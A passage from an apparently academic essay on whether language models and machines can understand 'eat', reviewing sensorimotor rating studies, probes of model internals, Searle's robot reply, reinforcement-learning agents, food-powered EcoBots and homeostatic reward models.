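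Training on a list of ratings can't teach a model what an unfamiliar food tastes like. If the model's ratings improved for words outside the list, it must already have had information about those words and learned to express it on the scale. Training on ratings of Dutch words also improved the model's ratings of English words, which supports the same conclusion.

However, Wu and colleagues found that training on questions and answers carried over poorly to ratings, and made the model no better at ratings for the mouth. This result bears on Evans's test of whether an animal can use one concept of eating in many thoughts. If a model drew on the same inner state whenever it dealt with lemons, we might expect training on one kind of task to help more with another. But the result doesn't settle the question, because people who can answer questions about wine don't always score bottles consistently.

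Asking which tastes are alike avoids the problem of items such as carpet, because every item is a taste. Raja Marjieh and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT models' similarity judgments correlated with people's for tastes, colors and musical pitch. The models must therefore have learned something about how tastes relate from what people say about them.

### Newer models and what comes to mind

Xu and colleagues compared four models from 2023 and later checked a newer one, DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as GPT-4. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models rated how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 things, such as taste and smell, emotion, or movement.

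The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. Because people disagree with each other, the highest score a model could reach is uncertain. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate it at about 0.89 in their main text but 0.78 in an appendix, and by the second estimate the best model was already close to the maximum. The ratings from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's very well on the senses, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but poorly on movement, with correlations no higher than 0.44.

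These results also help separate the effect of images from that of general ability. Qwen3 8B, a text-only model, scored 0.81 on the senses, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a similarly sized model that handles images, scored 0.30. Llama 3.1, also text-only, scored below zero with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 with 70 billion. So a model can rate sensory words much as people do without having seen a picture. But the scores combine taste and smell with color, touch, shape and sound, so they don't show how well these models do on taste alone.

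The models did much worse when they had to say what a word brought to mind. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations for each. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and physical properties, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and word associations, then compared how often models and people gave each kind of answer for each noun. No model had an average correlation with people above about 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models relied more on word associations than people did and mentioned internal states less often.

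The models tended to leave out internal states, which matters for eating because hunger and fullness are internal states. If "hunger" had been on the list, a person might have written "rumbling stomach", "bad mood" and "waiting for lunch", while a model might have written "famine", "appetite" and "poverty". This is only a guess, and "hunger" is less abstract than "justice".

The experiment doesn't show that the models are equally poor with words for foods. In a second experiment, the models' correlations with people for 119 concrete words ranged from 0.29 to 0.53, well above their scores for abstract words. Chlapanis and colleagues take this as evidence that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. But people's answers for the same concrete words reached a correlation of at least 0.92, so even the best model was far from the human pattern.

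The properties listed by larger models were no more humanlike than those listed by smaller ones, though larger models were much better at rating words. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have learned these features of words but don't use them as people do unless asked. The results fit that conclusion, but a model may also interpret the instruction to list what "comes to mind" differently than a person does. A person probably stops at a memory, whereas a model trained to give helpful answers may produce something closer to a dictionary entry.

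### Drying feet with a shirt

Someone who knows about food and other everyday objects also knows what people can do with them. In *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (2022), Jones, Chang and colleagues repeated an experiment that Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson had published in 2000. Each of its 18 short scenarios describes someone using an object in an unusual way. In one, Erik has been wading in a lake and needs to dry his feet. He uses either his shirt, which would work, or his glasses, which wouldn't. Neither word is closely associated with drying feet, so a reader has to think about the objects.

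The 123 people in the study rated how sensible each scenario was. To compare them with language models, Jones and colleagues measured each model's surprisal, which is higher for words to which the model assigns a lower probability. GPT-3's surprisal was higher for the glasses than for the shirt, but the surprisal of two smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, didn't differ between them. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13 percent of the variation in people's ratings, while whether the action was possible explained 34 percent. Jones and colleagues conclude that people use more than patterns among words when they read such sentences.

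In a better-known example from the same line of research, GPT-3 ranked a hamburger bun above a paper sandwich wrapper as a hair covering for someone working in a fast-food restaurant. In The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world*, Glenberg and Cameron Jones explain that people know the wrapper would work because they have hands that can fold paper and a head of about the right size. They argue that a model without a body can't determine on its own which objects are foldable.

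GPT-3 may have chosen the bun because "hamburger bun" is so closely associated with fast food. If so, it relied on the associations that the experiment was designed to make useless. But the argument about bodies is weaker than it seems, because a model that may be unable to discover that paper folds by folding some can still learn it from instructions for wrapping sandwiches. The shirt and glasses examples suggest that GPT-3 had learned some facts of this kind. Surprisal is also a partly unfair measure, because a sensible action can be rare in print. A more direct test would be to ask a current model to choose among the objects and explain its choice.

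Training on images may help models answer practical questions, but the evidence is confusing. In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) compared text-only Llama models with versions that could also process images, using questions without pictures. On questions about everyday physical tasks, the smaller text-only model answered 68.0 percent correctly and its counterpart with vision 77.5 percent. The difference was largest for questions full of concrete words, and Roy and colleagues think visual training gave those words better support. However, Meta, which makes the models, says it left the language part unchanged when it added vision. If only that part processed the questions without pictures, it is hard to see how training on images could have improved the answers.

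### Looking for food inside a model

All these tests depend on what a model writes, so they could miss some of what it has learned about food. Researchers can also examine the vectors inside the model. A different group, led by Ningyu Xu, did this in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), using models trained only to predict text, without later training on human feedback.

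In one study, researchers gave a model a few descriptions paired with words, then a new description, and recorded the model's vector just before it produced the missing word. If the description was "a sour yellow citrus fruit", the vector should stand for a lemon before the word "lemon" appears. Given 24 pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produced exactly the right word 89 percent of the time.

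The vectors for foods lay close together, apart from those for animals, tools and clothes. Processed foods were closer to animals and other natural things than most manufactured objects were, which fits earlier findings about how people organize concepts. Ningyu Xu and colleagues also used the vectors to score things on particular features, such as animals by speed. The scores correlated strongly with people's ratings for 48 of 52 combinations of category and feature. The researchers conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language, without any connection to the real world.

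Qihui Xu and colleagues, whose results with the Lancaster norms seem to show the opposite, measured something different. Their measure was how strongly people experience things through each sense, while this study mainly measured how people compare things and group them together. The two studies' findings on perception are similar. When people looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out, the model's vectors predicted their choices 52 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance and a maximum of about 68 percent given how consistent people were. The vectors did worst when people had chosen by color or texture. People born blind also know less about the colors of particular things than about most other features.

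Ningyu Xu and colleagues connect their results with the theory that meaning comes from conceptual role, and the results support Piantadosi and Hill's claim that text contains enough information for a model to learn much of that role. But the descriptions helped the model a great deal. A definition of "lemon" usually says that it is a fruit, so it isn't surprising that the resulting vector ends up near those for other fruits. Xu and colleagues also point out that models don't necessarily use these vectors when they write ordinary text. It is therefore unclear whether a model uses the same state to explain a recipe as it does to follow a story about a burnt hamburger.

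Chlapanis and colleagues looked for smaller parts of a model's inner state using a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. Each feature tends to respond to a recognizable kind of thing. In two Gemma 3 models, they found features whose activity correlated with people's sensory ratings, even though the models' own sensory ratings were poor. For most of the things people had rated, the correlations for the best features were between 0.6 and 0.8.

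These figures probably make the models look better than they are, because the best matches from a large set of features will include some that match partly by luck. To test whether a feature affected the model's output, Chlapanis and colleagues held it at a high value while the model listed properties. Raising the sensory feature increased the share of sensory and physical properties by about 5 percentage points. So the feature affects what the model writes, much as changing the stored position of a piece affected Othello-GPT's moves. But many of the features also responded to words outside their own area, and a feature for the senses in general is far from being a concept of eating.

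Even the vectors for pieces of words contain some information about taste. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) predicts sensorimotor ratings from such vectors and applies the method to made-up words. It reports a correlation of 0.54 between the predicted taste ratings and how often people chose a word, but no reliable correlation for the mouth. The result for taste may depend on resemblance to real words, since the similarity of an invented word like "lemaroon" to "lemon" and "macaroon" would influence both people's choices and a model's predictions.

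### What agreement with human ratings measures

A taste rating of 4.5 gives very little information about a food. In the made-up table, lemon and honey got almost the same score, but one is sour and the other sweet. A model could match people's ratings on the Lancaster norms perfectly and still fail to distinguish the taste of lemons from that of honey. Current models can obviously make this distinction, but the ratings don't measure it. Similarly, a high rating for the mouth doesn't distinguish eating from whistling.

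The ratings don't require experience either. Marta, who has never seen a durian, could guess that people experience durians mainly through taste and smell, because she knows they are fruit. Once Qihui Xu and colleagues changed their question to ask about human beings, Marta could have answered it about durians. Some models may not have had to work out the answer, since researchers had published the norms online years before.

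People may use similar shortcuts. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What can language models tell us about human cognition?*, explain that patterns among words often reflect the world. People go to the beach in summer, so they mention the two together, and someone planning a holiday may think of summer simply because the word comes to mind. Likewise, someone rating a long list of words may give "lemon" a high score for taste without imagining a lemon. If so, a model whose ratings match people's may be copying their quickest thinking.

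Low agreement with the norms can also be misleading. A person born without a sense of smell might give "lemon" 0 for smell if asked about their own experience. That answer would be correct, and it wouldn't show that they misunderstand the word. The norms describe what is typical of people who can see, hear, smell and taste, so they are a poor test of understanding for any person or system that lacks one of those senses.

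These studies give good evidence that models can learn from text which things people eat, how foods resemble one another and which words people associate with taste. A defender of premise 3 can accept all of this, because the premise concerns a connection with eating itself. On the sensorimotor reading, even perfect ratings wouldn't supply that connection, since they would still only describe other people's eating.

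Free lists of properties show what a word brings to mind without a hint from the researcher, so they seem like a better test. But developers could probably raise a model's score by training it to mention a rumbling stomach as often as people do, even though it has no stomach, just as Wu and colleagues trained a model to give more human ratings.

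## Machines that have goals, bodies or needs

Training a language model to write more about hunger wouldn't make it hungry, but engineers can build machines that pursue goals, pick things up or run out of power. Some people think these additions would supply the missing understanding. Researchers at Yale gave Searle an early version of this idea in response to his Chinese room argument, and he called it the robot reply. They imagined putting a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and having its program control walking, hammering nails, eating and drinking. They said such a robot would really understand, unlike Schank's story program.

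### Searle's answer to the robot reply

Searle first points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that understanding isn't only a matter of manipulating symbols, since they say a computer needs a camera and limbs to understand.

Searle then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from its camera, and some of those he hands back move its arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. The robot could see a dumpling, pick it up and put it in its mouth while he only matched symbols by their shapes. Searle concludes that the robot has no states that are about anything.

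Jerry Fodor replied in 1980 that the example shows only that a link with the world fails when it runs through a man in the robot's head, and that other kinds of link might succeed. The man's ignorance is also no better evidence about the whole robot than it was about the whole room.

Searle says that dogs have minds because we can't make sense of their behavior otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of the same sort of stuff as we are. He would also think that a robot that behaved like a dog had a mind, until he learned that a program accounted for its behavior. He allows that an artificial machine could understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he doesn't say which powers those are, so his argument doesn't help us much in deciding which machines understand.

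### An agent that looks for "food"

A simple machine with a goal is a simulated agent on a grid of squares. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in the future. Suppose that the agent gets 1 point, and the run ends, when it enters a square labeled "food". It learns to estimate the value of each square with the rule

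V(s) = r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for the next step, s′ is the square that step leads to, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a square next to the food is worth 1, a square two steps away is worth 0.9 and a square three steps away is worth 0.81. By always moving to a more valuable square, the agent reaches the food from anywhere on the grid.

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers misled a lot of people, most of all themselves, by naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He said a researcher should instead call the main loop "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does some of the work of understanding. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) repeats the passage as Melanie Mitchell quoted it.

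If we change the label "food" in the grid to "coin", the agent takes the same path and every value stays the same. Apart from its label, the "food" is just a position and the number 1. Renaming a rat's pellets wouldn't change anything either, but the pellets contain starch, and the rat's blood sugar rises when it eats them.

A programmer could make the label fit better by adding an energy counter that drops with every step, goes up on "food" squares and ends the run at zero. But the same program could equally describe a driver putting coins into a parking meter. Extra structure rules out some interpretations, as it did with "eat" and "breathe", without making the program about eating. Running the program also doesn't feed anything in the computer. Searle remarked in 1990 that nobody expects to digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion.

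The agent could also pass the test that rats pass when they stop working for a food that has made them ill. If it plans its moves with a stored map, and the programmer changes the value of "food" on the map to −1, it will avoid those squares immediately. So the test can show that an agent acts for the sake of an outcome, but it can't show that the outcome is food. In the rat experiments, the researchers already knew the outcome was food because they had put pellets in the cage.

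### The mushroom foragers

A more elaborate simulation has agents that use signals as well as looking for food. Cangelosi and Harnad, in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, wanted to know whether it is better to learn a category by trial and error ("toil") or from what others say ("theft"). Their foragers move around a grid of 400 squares with 40 mushrooms. The right action depends on two features:

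| Mushroom | What the forager should do |
|---|---|
| Black spots on top | Eat |
| Dark stalk | Mark the place |
| Both | Eat, mark and return later |
| Neither | Nothing |

Each forager is a small neural network. Its inputs are the direction of the nearest mushroom, five visible features (three of them irrelevant) and any call from another forager. Its outputs are movements, actions and the calls EAT, MARK and RETURN. The 20 most successful foragers in each generation of 100 have five offspring each. The offspring inherit their parents' starting connections, with some random changes, but nothing their parents learned.

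After 200 generations, the foragers could find mushrooms, and all of them learned by toil which to eat and which to mark. Cangelosi and Harnad then taught them when to return. Toilers learned this from the look of the mushrooms, while thieves learned it only from calls. On average, the best thieves correctly returned to 54.7 mushrooms and the best toilers to 44.1. When 50 thieves and 50 toilers competed for places in the next generation, only thieves remained after fewer than 10 generations.

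So theft (learning a category from others' signals) worked very well, but only for foragers that had already learned EAT and MARK by toil (trial and error). Cangelosi and Harnad think the same is true of human language, as Harnad argued with his dictionary example. On this view, a text-only model would have learned everything by theft, without first learning any categories by toil.

McDermott's warning applies here too. The foragers have no input for hunger, and a wrong choice doesn't make them ill. Instead, the program compares the network's output with the right answer and corrects the connections. In Cangelosi and Harnad's interpretation, the mushrooms with dark stalks give off a painful toxin, and digging a mark in the earth blocks its effects. In the network, eating and marking are two outputs that go with two features. If someone swapped the words "eat" and "mark" throughout, the simulation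 would run as before.

This means that "toil" in the simulation connects the call EAT with a feature and an output, not with eating. It doesn't undermine the result about learning, which doesn't depend on what the actions are.

### An agent that orders dinner

Suppose someone asks a language-model agent to order a vegetarian dinner for less than £15. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describes how such systems work. Ordinary software stores the goal and a record of past events, and puts them in a prompt with a description of the current situation, such as the restaurant's web page. The model writes what to do next, the software does it, and the cycle repeats until the order is placed.

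When an agent orders a pizza, the word "pizza" has a real effect. If the instruction said "coin" instead, no pizza would arrive. The word has this effect because the people who cook and deliver the food understand the order. The agent itself never touches food and doesn't need any.

Cappelen and Dever think that language models have desires. They start from Robert Stalnaker's view that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The dinner agent seems to meet this condition, since it will try another restaurant if the first is closed. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* also holds that language agents have beliefs and desires, and make plans to get what they desire.

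One objection is that desire involves being disposed to feel pleasure or displeasure, which a language model can't do. Cappelen and Dever offer three answers:

- Some human desires involve no pleasure. Dever wants to run another 50-kilometer race, but the thought of having run it gives him none.
- Pleasure may be no more than a state that moves someone to act, and a model could have a state like that.
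- If desire really does require felt pleasure, then we should conclude that language models feel pleasure, because we already have reason to think that they have desires.

The first answer is convincing. The third could be used against any requirement, so it will persuade only people who are already sure the models have desires.

Cappelen and Dever also discuss Searle's 1992 distinction between a man who is really thirsty, a dry lawn that is thirsty only as a figure of speech, and the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" ("I am very thirsty"), which is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. Searle would put a chatbot's "I'm starving" with the French sentence. Cappelen and Dever reply that people's thoughts can also get their content from language, as when someone learns to think about quarks by learning the word. This reply works well for quarks but less well for thirst,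 because a baby can be thirsty before it learns any language.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but those trained by supervised learning are not. Supervised learning teaches a system to give the right output for each input, so a program that learns to name the dishes in photographs only has to match each picture with a name. A program that learns by reinforcement to order dinner has to choose actions for what they lead to, such as opening the menu, which is useful only because it makes the next step possible.

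Being an agent may still not be enough for having desires. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin argued in 2024 that many language-model agents really are agents and represent their goals, but probably don't desire them. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he comes across, though he sees nothing good about doing so. The man's state produces action, but it seems wrong to call it a desire in the full sense. Butlin thinks that desire also requires two things:

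1. The system must use the goal in practical reasoning, where the standard of success is whether an action serves the goal.
2. The system must acquire and revise its goals in ways that tend to make them fit together, as when frustration leads someone to give up a hopeless plan.

The dinner agent might meet the first condition, depending on what its model learned in training. It fails the second because its goal is a line of text that the user typed and can delete.

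Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini disagree with Butlin. They argue that language agents have desires according to nearly every leading theory of mind, and that anyone who adds further conditions must justify them. They exclude puppets, because a puppeteer's beliefs about each movement explain everything a puppet does. They think this exclusion doesn't apply to language agents, because no designer has beliefs about each thing an agent does.

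But even if the dinner agent has a desire, it is a desire for somebody else to have a meal. This goes beyond the rats, which gave no sign of thinking about another rat's eating. The agent still falls short of them in one way, because it stops when the website confirms the order, while a hungry rat would keep trying to get food. If the pizza never arrived, the agent would still have finished its task, unless somebody complained.

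### Robots that run on flies

Around 2000, Ian Kelly, Owen Holland and Chris Melhuish in Bristol developed SlugBot, a robot that hunted slugs on farmland. It had a long arm with a camera and a gripper, and it used red light to make the slugs stand out from the ground. They planned to ferment the slugs into gas to generate the robot's power, but the prototype ran on ordinary batteries.

Melhuish later worked with Ioannis Ieropoulos and others on a series of robots called EcoBots. EcoBot-II, from the mid-2000s, carried fuel cells containing microbes. The researchers put dead flies into the cells, the microbes broke the flies down, and electrodes collected the electrons released. The robot stored the charge until it had enough to move a few centimeters toward a light. Eight flies could keep it going this way for days. EcoBot-III, from 2010, also took in food from a dispenser and got rid of its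 waste.

EcoBot-II took in food, broke it down and stopped if the food ran out, so it met a need by consuming food, which the dinner agent never does. The robot relied on microbes to digest the flies, but that doesn't mean only the microbes ate them, because cows eat grass and also rely on microbes to digest it.

Yet nothing in EcoBot-II seems to be about food. It moved toward light, not flies, and when its charge ran low, it waited instead of searching. Searle made a related point, that we can describe his stomach as processing information, with food going in and food products coming out, but this gives us no reason to think it understands anything.

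A hungry animal looks for food and uses it. SlugBot did only the first, and EcoBot-II did only the second. A robot that did both could still be only something like the bacterium that swims toward sugar. For it to be more like the rat, its need for food would have to affect what it learned to do.

### Rewards that depend on need

In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a way to connect need with reinforcement learning. In their theory, an animal has a set point for each thing its body regulates, such as energy, water or temperature. Its drive, D, measures how far it is from all of them:

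D = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present level of one quantity, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m determine how much large shortages count compared with small ones. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose that energy is the only quantity, its set point is 10, n is 4 and m is 2. D is then the square of the distance from 10. A snack that adds 3 units of energy has these effects:

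| Energy before | Energy after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The same snack is very rewarding to a hungry animal, less rewarding to a slightly hungry one and unpleasant to one that is nearly full. In the grid world, "food" was always worth 1 point. The formula also makes needs interact. If the animal in the first row is also 6 units short of water, eating lowers its drive only from about 51 to 37, so the reward is about 14 instead of 27. Thirst makes food less attractive, as it often does in real animals.

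Digestion is too slow for an animal to learn right away how a mouthful of food will affect its body, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the animal estimates the effect from taste. This helps explain why a calorie-free sweetener can reward a rat.

The formula fits Matthen's dog at its bowl better than a rat at its lever. Like the rats, a program that stored only its past rewards would have to eat when full before it learned that food is worth less in that state.

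In a simulation, h is still only a number, and we could call it "time left on the meter". In a robot like EcoBot, it could measure charge from digested flies. Suppose that such a robot learned to go where the flies were when its charge was low, and to stay put when it was high. An inner state that guided it would have survived training because it helped the robot get fed, which is what Millikan's principle asks for. This hypothetical robot is the best candidate so far for a machine connected with food in the way a hungry animal is. It would still know no words, and its designers would have chosen the set point. (Evolution chose the rat's, so that difference may not matter.)

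### A robot that makes coffee and a robot that fetches butter

Robots run by multimodal models connect words with handling objects. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence described π\*0.6, a model that takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and controls a robot's arms. It first learned from people's demonstrations. The robot then practiced, while people corrected some of its mistakes and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. A second network learned to predict how close the robot was to success, and the model used these predictions to learn which of its actions had helped. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour, and one robot made coffee for more than twelve hours.

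When a robot running π\*0.6 dropped a cup, the failure could change the model, whereas SayCan's failures could not change its model. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, states inside π\*0.6 are therefore good candidates for being about cups and coffee. It is less clear what would make any of them about *drinking*, because the task ends once the coffee is ready. Robots that feed people who can't use their arms have a task closer to eating, because they succeed when the person takes a bite.

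Connecting a general-purpose chatbot to a body doesn't make it a good robot controller. In October 2025, Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, in which language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and had to bring somebody butter. One part of the task was to identify the package of butter from clues such as a "keep refrigerated" label. The best model averaged 40 percent across the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95 percent. Newer models may do better. The models mostly struggled to plan movements and notice what the person was doing, which are not failures to understand "butter".

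In one run, the robot vacuum cleaner had a low battery and couldn't dock with its charger. The model in control, Claude Sonnet 3.5, wrote pages of increasingly theatrical text about the crisis, including a line adapted from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This is weak evidence that the model feared running out of power, because the battery level reached it as text, and fiction is full of failing machines that talk this way. More importantly, the model was running on computers elsewhere, so if anything in the system needed the battery charged, it was the vacuum cleaner and not the model that wrote the text.

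### Whether something has to be at stake

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a machine can be intelligent without a body. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. In their view, all of these except prediction require grounding, which means that something outside the symbols gives the symbols consistent meanings. A program can get this grounding by acting online and observing the results. Their example is an agent that must earn a set amount of money in a fixed time, perhaps by fixing code or selling small programs, and that drops the methods that don't make money.

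They acknowledge that some theories tie intelligence to staying alive, but reply that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal", and that a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital world would serve the same purpose. If they are right, the rat's hunger is only one of many possible motives. But in a footnote they assume that computing power and energy cost the agent almost nothing, so nothing happens to it if it fails to make money.

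Lynn, Loyall and Niehaus (2023), in *Growing An Embodied Generative Cognitive Agent*, take a strong form of the opposite position for the sake of argument. They propose that a brain's basic goal is to keep the body working and that every other goal is a refinement of that one. Even changing a light bulb includes raising one's blood pressure enough to climb a stepstool. They also propose that things have meaning only in relation to a goal, so that a chair is something to stand on for a person who needs to change a bulb and has no stepstool.

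Whether something is food depends on the needs and body of the creature that might eat it. Eggs and grass would not be food in a world where nothing needed to eat. In our world, an egg is food to a hungry person, but a painter may see it as a way to bind pigment. Grass is food for a cow but not for a dog, because their bodies differ.

However, a person can know that grass is food for cows without needing any grass. Grass is food for cows because they need it, and the person only has to know about that need. The argument therefore shows that the concept of food involves *someone's* need, but Lynn and colleagues would have to show that it must be the thinker's own. They could say that people understand a cow's need because they have needs themselves. That may be how people do it, but there may be other ways.

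*Desire homuncularism* suggests that complex desires must be built from simpler ones, and that the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and perhaps language models too, seem to lack desires built this way and so have no "skin in the game". In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials and giving them the task of keeping themselves in working order. They thought such robots might come to have something like feelings.

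AlphaGo is no worse off if it loses, whereas a rat that fails to find food will starve. This difference is a good reason to doubt that AlphaGo cares about winning. Ma and Narayanan can accept this, since they say even an "uncaring" program could be intelligent. The dispute about "eat" then depends on whether understanding the word requires caring about food. A person on a drip doesn't need to eat and may not want to, but still understands the word. Understanding it therefore doesn't require a present need or desire, though it might require a past one.

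A machine that needed to eat might still feel nothing when it did. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin starts from the idea that experiences that feel good or bad represent things as good or bad, and asks what a state needs in order to do that. A reward of 27 might make a robot return to the flies without representing them as good. Even if it did represent them as good, the robot might feel nothing.

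The table compares the four machines with a rat and a person. "Needs food" means needing food itself to keep going, so electricity from a socket doesn't count.

| | Competence with "eat" | Contact with food | Needs food | Wants food | Experience of eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agent on a grid | None | None | No | No, it seeks a labeled square | No |
| Agent that orders dinner | High | Only through other people | No | Disputed, and at most for someone else | No |
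| EcoBot-II | None | Digests it with microbes | Yes | No | No sign of any |
| Robot run by a multimodal model | Varies, often high | Sees and handles it | No | Disputed, and at most for someone else | No |
| Rat | None | Eats it | Yes | Often | Probably |
| Person | High | Eats it | Yes | Often | Yes |
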